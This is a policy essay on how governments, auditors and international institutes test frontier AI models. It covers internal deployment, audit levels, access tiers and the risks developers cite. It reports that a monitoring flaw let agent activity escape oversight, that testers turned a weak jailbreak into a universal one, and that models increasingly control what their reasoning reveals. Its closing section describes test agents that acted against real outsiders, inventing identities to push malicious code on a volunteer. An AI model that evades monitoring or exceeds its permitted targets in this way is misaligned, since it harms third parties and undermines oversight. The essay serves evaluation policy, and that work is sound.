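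In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to manage serious risks throughout a model's life. Their reports to the AI Office must describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the detailed report is due when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper find that if a model stays inside the company, the regulator mostly gets a high-level description of the company's safety process, plus reports of serious incidents. They think the AI Act probably covers a model once a company builds it into a system for its own use, but no one has tested this reading. The Commission's broad powers to demand access would help little if it didn't know the model existed.

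The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the US Senate has a similar gap. It bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but the ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could use a very capable model internally for years, and the government might learn of it only from a whistleblower. Released products at least generate complaints, press coverage and outside research.

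### What testing inside a company would take

The best evidence on how to test internal use comes from two assessments by private research groups, which Charnock and colleagues describe in their paper on embedded assessments. In March 2026, one staff member from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. He found several new weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting caused the company's software to mislabel agent activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

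The second assessment shows how easily access can fall short. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The results of a single visit also go out of date quickly. If an evaluator examines an internal agent in January, the company may retrain it and give it new tools throughout February, so by March the system could be rather different from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with access equal to that of the employees who do similar work. This would be expensive for a national evaluator. Stationing two people at each of the five companies that have agreements with CAISI would take ten specialists,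 in addition to the staff needed to test new releases. Still, only a few companies develop frontier models, so the work is bounded in a way that product testing is not.

Trust may be harder to arrange than staff. A tester inside a company will overhear things unrelated to the test, including plans that a competitor would pay for. Other industries have ways of dealing with this. For example, nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. Companies would also fear that a government tester's finding could take a product off the market, a fear the June export controls created. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host independent evaluators, but their promises do not specifically include governments.

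No government evaluator is publicly known to have tested a model that was used only inside a company. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview after Anthropic had decided against a general release, but it measured the model's hacking ability, not its work for Anthropic. UK AISI's study of whether models would sabotage safety research did test for a danger of internal use, but in an artificial setting. Companies may already have been using other models internally when UK AISI and CAISI tested them before release, but the evaluators examined them as future products. METR, a nonprofit, has tested some of the most advanced internal models and reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks its models pose.

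Governments may have more success if they first ask for narrower access than an open-ended place inside a company. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests and answers, according to Charnock and colleagues. The testers found ways past the classifiers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. A similar test of the software that monitors a company's internal agents would be a practical next step, since one METR researcher found new flaws in such software in three weeks.

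## The case for sharing the work with auditors and other countries

On one view, a national evaluator should test only a few models itself and rely on independent auditors and other countries' institutes for the rest. METR, a private nonprofit, found the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring software, which suggests that a government doesn't have to employ everyone who tests a model.

The main reason to share the work is that no government evaluator has the staff to test everything. The danger is that a government comes to depend on results it cannot check, from auditors whom the developers pay or from countries with their own interests.

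### What an auditor would do

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts examine companies' practices and verify their safety claims, using confidential information. Private organizations would do most of this work, while governments would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, much as they do in financial auditing. The paper argues that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that leaving the audits to governments would concentrate too much power over AI.

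The auditor would examine the whole company instead of a single model. A developer usually has many models at once, including research versions and variants for particular customers, so an accurate test of its best-known product may reveal little about its riskiest one. The auditor would also examine how the company protects its model weights, uses its computing power and decides on releases. UK AISI and CAISI rarely conduct reviews this broad.

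Audits differ in depth, so the proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels" that show how much readers can trust a result. The costs and dates below are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with filters on or off | Abilities that are hard to elicit; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
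| 2 | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

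Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. They intend level 4 for situations where the two sides expect each other to cheat, such as an agreement between the US and China.

A level 1 audit is a weak substitute for a government test. The auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and a specialist government team would probably be better at testing for biological weapons risks. In a level 2 audit, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure, and government evaluations mostly lack these checks.

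Level 2 audits of the five companies that have agreements with CAISI would cost at least $5 million, nearly half of CAISI's annual budget. That is a small sum for the companies, which is one reason people expect them to pay.

Private auditing would not quickly produce new experts. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. Auditing firms that grew quickly might hire some of their staff from UK AISI. The proposal also covers only closed models, so governments would still need a plan for open-weight ones. Several of the paper's many authors work for groups that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the demand for it.

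### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight American and British organizations founded in December 2025, recommends AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for contracts between developers and outside evaluators. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the evaluator's pay must not depend on the results. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and must be free to choose its own methods. Without that freedom, a company could hire an evaluator to repeat a test the company already knew its model would pass.

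An evaluator paid a flat fee still wants next year's contract. Rules in other fields treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier companies willing to hire it. The paper concedes that AI might need a higher limit, although auditors could also take on clients outside frontier AI. It cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients.

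The obvious remedy is for someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Insurers are a promising candidate because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. Regulators could also pay auditors from a pooled fund or an industry levy. The paper does not choose among these options, but it calls for progress on them by the end of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, collecting the first contributions.

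With a common fund, no company would pay its own auditor directly. But if the companies jointly decided who received the money, an evaluator that embarrassed one company might lose its income from all of them, so the fund would need trustees whom the companies could not remove. A compulsory levy would be safer, but it would require a law.

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Standard contracts and public disclosure of their terms would make this harder, and a regulator could nearly eliminate the problem by assigning auditors from an accredited list. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that inspects the auditors' work and can revoke their accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

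Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company may soften its findings to keep its access to the next model. UK AISI and CAISI have the same problem, so it is a better argument for a legal right of access than for preferring government testers to private ones.

### Who may see classified threat information

Private auditors usually can't see the classified information that some tests require. Brundage and colleagues accept that level 4 audits would therefore probably need government involvement, and that some auditors might need security clearances.

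Most audit work doesn't require secrets. An auditor can check whether a company followed its release rules without knowing how to make a nerve agent. A government team can run the classified tests and give the auditor a short conclusion. This division seems sensible, but it works less well across borders. Governments give most clearances to their own citizens, and export controls may stop foreign auditors from seeing some technical information. A British firm auditing an American company might therefore have to accept the American government's conclusion about the AI system's most dangerous abilities.

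### A British assurance industry

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that UK AISI should help build up private firms that test AI for customers, a business known as AI assurance. The institute lost its early access to new models for 17 days in the fall of 2026, and they want it to do more work that doesn't depend on American companies or the White House.

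They would start with Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. If it became the industry standard, new firms would not have to build their own tools, and staff could move between firms without retraining. The institute could also help the government decide what to require of firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which accredits testing laboratories, could certify firms that meet those requirements.

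The economic case rests partly on a government estimate that the British industry, which now adds a little over £1 billion a year, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. The forecast is ambitious, and the government that made it wants the industry to grow.

The plan suits products better than unreleased models. A hospital or power company can require independent testing before buying an AI system, but a certified British firm has no more right than UK AISI to see an unreleased American model. Asking one body to promote an industry and help set its standards is also risky, though leaving certification to a separate service would reduce that risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the plan would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

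### Dividing the work between countries

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Its founding statement, agreed in Seoul in May 2024, called for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes, meaning that they should do different jobs and be able to use each other's results. The Network has since narrowed its focus to the science of measuring AI, and the UK is coordinating it in 2026.

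*The AI Safety Institute International Network*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the Network's first meeting, argued that members could save time and money by dividing up research instead of repeating it. Companies would benefit too, because proving a product safe by ten measures in ten places might be prohibitively expensive. But cooperation takes up the time of a small number of experts, so CSIS wanted the Network to set specific goals and deadlines.

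In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members. They would have votes and access to everything the Network shares, and would need strong cybersecurity. Countries newer to the subject would be associates, who could join working groups and see some of the material. Companies, universities and others could take part as observers.

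The tiers would also offer a way to involve China. Existing members might refuse to admit its government but accept particular Chinese researchers or university centers as associates or observers. For smaller countries, Adan and colleagues suggest regional institutes, since creating one in every country could be wasteful. They would limit methods for testing national security risks to countries that already share intelligence with each other.

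Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are still far from being able to rely on each other's most important tests. The Network's first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for independent evaluators and covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out red-teaming, agent tests, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. One government can therefore use the guide to judge another's score on a set of biology questions, but not the other's conclusion that an agent could break into a bank.

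According to the guide, evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but they may need different prompts for different models to get each model's best performance. Two institutes could therefore use identical prompts and still make an unfair comparison.

### What institutes should share

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes that these two institutes, which have the most to share, give the Network any useful information unless it includes a company's proprietary information or a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. They might still share the withheld information with a trusted ally. Thurnherr recommends deciding less clear cases individually.

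| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing software; standards for evaluation and risk management; definitions of AI incidents; lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Test results, once the model is public; detailed test methods; early research; forecasts of risks and abilities |
| Withhold from the Network | Test results before a model's release; access to unreleased models; weights and other company secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

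Whether to share detailed methods is a hard question because a good technique for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities is also useful to a criminal. Results can be sensitive too, since they may show a rival which lines of research are worth pursuing.

The rule would protect companies' trust but limit how much countries can divide the work. If Britain found that an unreleased model could attack hospital networks, Kenya would not learn this through the Network until the model was public. A country that relied entirely on others' tests would miss the early warning that makes pre-release testing valuable. As a compromise, countries could share a short warning about which systems to patch, without naming the model or describing the test.

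Thurnherr notes that companies' trust would matter less if the institutes could compel companies to share information. By that reasoning, the EU's AI Office may now be freer to share than UK AISI, though it would still have to protect trade secrets.

Canada's industry department (ISED) takes nearly the opposite position. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, so that readers can judge a test's quality and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. This is important for any government that relies on someone else's result, because a score alone doesn't show how hard the tester tried. The AI Security Institute lists what to share among the Network members' open questions.

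### What a country without frontier companies should test

A country with no frontier developers could repeat the tests that Britain and America run, specialize in something those countries do badly, or accept their results.

Repeating tests can be useful, though the tenth repetition adds much less than the second. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same methods and so makes the same mistakes. UK AISI's and CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 matched closely, which made both more credible.

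Suppose the full set of tests on one model takes ten staff-weeks. If all ten members of the Network ran it, they would use 100 staff-weeks. If two members ran it and the other eight each spent two staff-weeks testing the model in their own languages, they would use 36, and they would learn things they would have missed by all running the same tests.

Language is probably the best specialty for a small institute. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network's members agree that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship varied by language. Kenya's institute could check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili, which would be harder for a team in London. A country can also specialize in a sector it knows well, or in testing applications, as Singapore has done.

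A small institute can usually accept a larger institute's results on general hacking or biology skills if the larger one reports which version of the model it tested, what access its testers had and how they elicited the model's abilities. It has less reason to accept them if the government that ran the tests has a commercial or political interest in the outcome, or publishes only some of its results. The small institute could guard against unreliable results by retesting a few open-weight models each year and comparing its scores with the larger institute's.

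### The Paris Call

At a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron in Paris on November 9, 2026, governments and companies agreed on a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and recognize that the International Network can help make results more comparable. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and red-teaming protocols.

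The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows some outside testing could probably keep this promise without changing anything. It could also decide for itself that a particular test was not appropriate.

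The list of signatories has changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, and says it remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

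*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but they already have agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI. Google also has agreements with both, so its absence makes little practical difference to government testing. Meta's absence matters more, because it has no agreement with CAISI and has not signed the EU's Code of Practice. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either.

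CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc's outlet that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration also contains no shared limits on acceptable risk. Its most useful part may be the repository, because a small institute could use the tools and compare its own results with others'. But the signatories set no date for the repository, and it will hold only non-sensitive findings, so it is unlikely to include warnings about unreleased models.

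## What each level of access lets a tester do, and why developers withhold it

Neither the Paris Call nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what access an outside evaluator should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a vocabulary for specifying it, which separates three things a developer can give or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. A tester can have plenty of one and little of another, such as three months with only the public chatbot.

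### From the public service to the model's internals

The table splits black-box access in two, because a tester who sees only a model's text can learn much more if the developer turns off the safeguards.

| Access | Tests it adds | Errors that remain | What the developer risks | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service only | Checks on the product as customers get it | Safeguards hide ability; warnings come after release | Little beyond ordinary use | Normal account controls |
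| Black-box before release, safeguards on | Attacks on safeguards while the developer can still fix them | A refusal can look like inability | Leaks about an unannounced model | Nondisclosure agreements, expiring accounts |
| Black-box, helpful-only model with visible reasoning | Direct measurement of dangerous abilities | Poor elicitation, hidden abilities, backdoors | Misuse of an unprotected model | Vetted staff, logging, isolated test networks |
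| Grey-box | Retraining on the tester's data, exact probabilities, filter scores | Abilities and backdoors that these methods don't reach | Clues to the model's design, leaked ways past the filters | An interface that returns only agreed outputs |
| White-box | Searches of activations and gradients, retraining toward any goal | New methods that testers can misread | Reconstruction or theft of the weights | Weights stay on the developer's servers, or testers work on site |

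A tester with only the public service has the same access as a customer. The product's filters block many dangerous questions, and usage limits may prevent the tester from asking enough questions to get a statistically meaningful result. The developer may also replace the model during the study, so nobody can repeat it. But the public will use the model this way, so a tester who gets a working attack plan out of it has found a real problem.

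Early access with the safeguards on gives the developer time to fix what the tester finds. It is a good way to test the safeguards and a poor way to measure ability. Suppose a model can finish 60% of a set of five-step tasks, but it refuses one step in ten and each refusal ends the attempt. The tester will see a success rate of

0.6 × 0.9^5 ≈ 0.35

The model appears to finish 35% of the tasks. If the developer had decided that a model needs extra protection once it can do half of them, this one would seem safely below that threshold. With ten-step tasks of the same difficulty, the apparent rate would fall to 21%.

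The calculation assumes that refusals are random, in which case a tester can get past them by trying again. If the model always refuses a particular step, no number of attempts will reveal whether it could have done the rest of the task.

A helpful-only model removes most of this problem. The reduced-safeguard versions that CAISI gets may not all be helpful-only, though, because "reduced" can refer to filters, refusal training or both. Filters are separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs, and a developer can switch them off in minutes. Refusal training changes the model itself, so removing it takes a different version of the model. When UK AISI tested models' hacking skills in July 2026, the developers' cyber filters were off, but the models were not helpful-only variants, according to a passage from the institute's technical report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s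 Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If a test report says only "safeguards removed", readers can't tell whether the model still had its refusal training.

Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working on a problem, helps a tester tell a refusal from a failure. When a model gives a wrong answer to a chemistry question, its reasoning can show whether it tried and failed or decided to avoid giving the real answer. This evidence is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

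Even with a helpful-only model, a black-box tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the tester thinks of. Black-box testing is therefore a bad way to look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. If the trigger is an odd string of 12 characters, the tester will almost certainly never type it.

Grey-box access lets the tester do more than ask the model questions. Charnock and colleagues include retraining the model on the tester's own data. They call retraining white-box only when the tester also chooses the loss function, the formula that determines how the model's learned numbers change.

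Retraining a model lets a tester find out what it could easily learn as well as what it does now. For example, some developers remove dangerous biology from the training data. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well as a safeguard for open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning. A tester who can only question such a model would find that it knows little that is dangerous, but one who can retrain it would find out how much work it takes to put the knowledge back. Retraining tests matter most for open-weight models and for closed models that customers can retrain through a paid service.

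Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers saves a tester many queries. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a dangerous question one time in a thousand. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the correct one at least once, while a tester who sees the probabilities can get that figure from a single query. This works well for short answers but is much less useful for a 50-step cyberattack that a model could carry out in countless ways.

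Filter scores also help a tester by showing how close a request came to being blocked. The tester can then change the wording and see whether the score improves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given UK AISI and CAISI scores of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the government testers also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one, which worked on many kinds of harmful request. Developers don't give filter scores to ordinary customers because criminals would find them very useful too.

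With white-box access, a tester can change a model's activations directly instead of searching for a prompt that brings out an ability, using the gradients to work out which changes move the model closer to a harmful answer. Testers can also train a small program, called a probe, to recognize the pattern of activations that appears when a model says something false. Both methods are fairly new, and a probe that works on simple lies may miss more complicated ones.

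Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence of its value came from experiments that compared levels of access on open-weight models.

Deeper access also can't fix an unrealistic test. The AI Security Institute could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because the institute's cyber ranges did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. Seeing the model's activations would not have answered that question.

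### What the developer tells the tester

A developer can share information about the training data, how it deploys the model, its own test results, and its safeguards. Some of this is easy to provide, such as the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions a developer gives a model. If the prompt includes an instruction to avoid discussing pathogens, a tester who has read it won't take the model's failure to discuss them as evidence that it lacks the information.

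Testers can use the developer's own results to check theirs. If a company's engineers got a 70% success rate on hacking tasks and an outside tester got 40%, the tester probably set the model up badly. A company that doesn't want to share its figures can still say whether they agree with the tester's. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was better than nothing, though METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

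Full reports and transcripts would let the tester look for mistakes in the company's own testing. For instance, a company might have tested its model only with the safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone who got past them. But the transcripts may contain details about particular pathogens or weaknesses in the filters. The company can redact these details or let testers read the transcripts in a supervised room.

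Testers need access to the model as well as information about it, because they could read every document about its training data and still miss a backdoor. They also need time to use that information, since a team with five days to test a model is unlikely to spend two of them reading.

### Short windows and small samples

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most model evaluations. Testers have often had much less. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025, and outside testers also had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.

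There are fewer figures for 2026. METR and Redwood Research spent their six days at OpenAI investigating an incident, not testing a new model. UK AISI released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but that date doesn't show how long the testers had the model beforehand. The 30-day maximum in the US order of June is about 21 business days. A developer that offered the maximum would just meet the European standard, and one that offered a week would fall well short.

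With one to three weeks, a tester can run existing question sets, try known jailbreaks and find obvious problems. There is usually no time to design a new test or rebuild one that failed for a trivial reason, such as an agent being unable to open a file. Charnock and colleagues note that the developer may keep changing the model during a longer window. A tester given four weeks could therefore finish with a thorough report on a version that nobody will use.

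A test result can go out of date within weeks. UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the launch. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the newer version solved "Cooling Tower", a cyber range no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

The number of attempts also matters. If the true success rate is 30%, a tester with time for only three attempts has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes.

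The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Suppose a tester makes 30 separate attempts to get past a filter and the filter stops all of them. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, the tester looks for the rate p at which 30 clean attempts in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

The filter could therefore still fail nearly 10% of the time. After 300 attempts without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the approximate limit. The limit applies only to attacks like those tested, so a tester who tried 300 versions of one clumsy jailbreak would learn little about whether the filter stops a clever one.

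A tester who can make only a few attempts may miss a dangerous capability, and refusals make this more likely. If a model can complete a dangerous five-step task 5% of the time, a tester who makes 30 attempts with a helpful-only version has a 21% chance of seeing no successes. If the model also refuses one step in ten, that chance rises to 41%. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts will probably still succeed at least once despite the refusals.

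A tester may not be able to make 300 attempts in a short window. If each attempt takes ten hours and the developer's limits allow five at once, a tester can make 60 attempts in five days and would need 25 days for 300. UK AISI estimated that each attempt at a long cyber range with Anthropic's Opus models cost roughly $85. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $25,000, and 300 attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost around $500,000, nearly 5% of CAISI's annual budget.

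Limits on use can also cut each attempt short. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changed its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. In separate work with Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking skills, UK AISI found that evaluators need to let recent models generate a lot of text to judge the models' cyber abilities. A tester who has to stop an agent after an hour may record a failure on a task the agent would have solved with two more hours.

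Testers can get more from a limited number of attempts by using a free tool from the institute, which stops running a test once its estimate is stable and uses the remaining attempts where the results are uncertain. A developer that can't delay its launch could partly compensate by giving testers deeper access, for example to the model's probabilities.

### Three access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They match the levels to the three standards the Code uses to explain what "appropriate" might mean.

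| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, visible reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | System prompt, excluded training topics, statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" | Minor updates, low-risk models |
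| AL2 | Grey-box, including retraining, probabilities and filter scores | Also the internal test methods and detailed settings | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, including activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Also full internal test reports and the contents of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" | Models whose release depends on the test |

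AL1 requires more than its description, "minimal information", suggests. Early access with the safeguards on doesn't meet it. Neither does a week of access to a helpful-only model, so the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of AL1 on time alone.

The Code doesn't explicitly require developers to give outside testers helpful-only models before release. The paper infers this from the Code's rules for monitoring after release, which require signatories to give evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the visible reasoning. The paper argues that providing the same versions earlier would cost about the same and be about as risky, so developers should probably do so. This inference is sensible, but the Commission or a court could read the Code differently.

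The evidence for AL2 as the state of the art comes from separate cases. For example, OpenAI has let outsiders retrain models and has also provided probabilities. There is less evidence that any one evaluator has had full AL2 access to a single unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 "clearly within reach", since each part has been done before and the security risks seem manageable.

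The levels apply to the Code's signatories and the evaluators they work with. They do not bind CAISI or UK AISI, whose access depends on their own agreements. But governments could use the levels to label their own tests. If UK AISI said it had tested a model at AL1 for six days, an institute in another country would know roughly how far to trust a clean result.

### Why developers hold back

Developers most fear losing the weights, since anyone who steals them has the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites this leak as an example of accidental exposure. The leak is a good argument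 against sending out copies of a model, but a weaker one against letting testers use a model that stays on the developer's computers.

Trade secrets can also leak through a model's outputs and through evaluators. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model returns can reveal the size of its internal layers, and they have used such methods to recover part of a commercial model. An evaluator who spends time at one company and then at its competitor may unintentionally pass on a useful technique. This concern applies to government testers too, because they visit several rival companies.

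Giving testers access also takes staff time. Engineers have to prepare the special version, set up accounts, answer questions and fix what breaks, usually in the weeks before a launch, when they are busiest. A four-week test could delay the launch, and because new models appear every few weeks, the company might lose customers to a competitor. An embarrassing result could also damage the company's reputation if it became public.

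Hurel and colleagues try to show which kinds of access carry which risks. They held three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies in late 2025, drew on 39 experts in all, and produced a matrix of ratings. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leaks |
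|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

The full matrix also covers stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test ends. These make every other risk worse. They have little to do with how deep the access is, so a company could refuse white-box access on security grounds and still leave accounts from earlier tests open.

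The ratings describe how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker, not how likely a tester is to be an attacker or to be hacked by one. Sending queries, for instance, is rated "high" for bypassing safeguards, but every customer can send queries, so a government tester adds little to that risk once a model is on sale. The extra risk comes from testers' access to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards.

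Google supported the project and frontier companies took part in the workshops, which may help explain why the matrix gives weight to developers' worries. It focuses on evaluators from private companies and independent researchers, and leaves out government evaluators. Governments may be safer partners because they have vetted staff and secure buildings. But they are also attractive targets for foreign spies, and a company may fear that a government will use what it learns for something other than safety.

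### Ways to give access safely

With a controlled interface, the weights stay on the developer's computers. The tester sends an instruction, such as a request to retrain the model on a certain file or return the activations for a certain prompt, and the computers carry it out and send back only the agreed output. This protects well against outright theft of the weights and can support most grey-box and some white-box tests. The developer still has to watch for a tester who tries to reconstruct the model from thousands of outputs.

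A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from people who control the rest of the machine. In principle, the developer could put its model inside, the tester could add secret questions, and neither would see the other's material. This would suit governments, which don't want to show a company how they test for knowledge of nerve agents. But enclaves need all parties online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

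The oldest solution is to have testers work on the developer's machines, in a secure room in its building, and leave without copying anything. Banks, drug companies and their regulators have long used escorts, reading rooms and temporary accounts.

Classified facilities are a government version of the locked room, and CAISI's agreements with companies already allow for them. They protect the government's threat information as well as the company's secrets. However, to have a closed model tested there, a company would have to either trust the government with the weights or build a secure link to the facility. Foreign testers would usually be unable to enter.

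Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log and review testing sessions, a common safeguard that would help them spot theft. But a developer that reads the logs also learns the test questions and could train its next model to do well on them. The Commission can avoid this by having logging turned off. A reasonable compromise might be for someone outside the company to keep the logs and open them only after an incident.

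These measures also take staff time, which developers say they lack. In RUSI's list of safeguards, the developer is responsible for every technical measure, from enclaves to expiring passwords. Standard contracts and a single contact person for testers would save some of that work. A company could also reuse a good testing interface for every model and evaluator, so the objection about staff time should weaken over time, at least for large companies.

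The other objections differ in strength. The risk of theft justifies keeping the weights on the developer's computers, but it doesn't justify refusing testers a helpful-only model, which they can use without holding the weights. Trade secrets are a fair reason to withhold details of the training data. Launch dates do put pressure on developers, but developers set those dates and could plan for four weeks of testing.

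### When testing itself causes harm

In the summer of 2026, developers gained a better reason for caution. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the hacking exercise that led the British institute to pause its riskiest tests. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The developers' cyber filters were off, and the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise.

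UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was the supply-chain attack, in which an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. On July 28 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

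The institute had left the internet open, so the agents did not break out of a sealed environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not cover the open internet. Some instructions also contained errors that made the task look impossible by the intended route, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. UK AISI acknowledged that open access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models and that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

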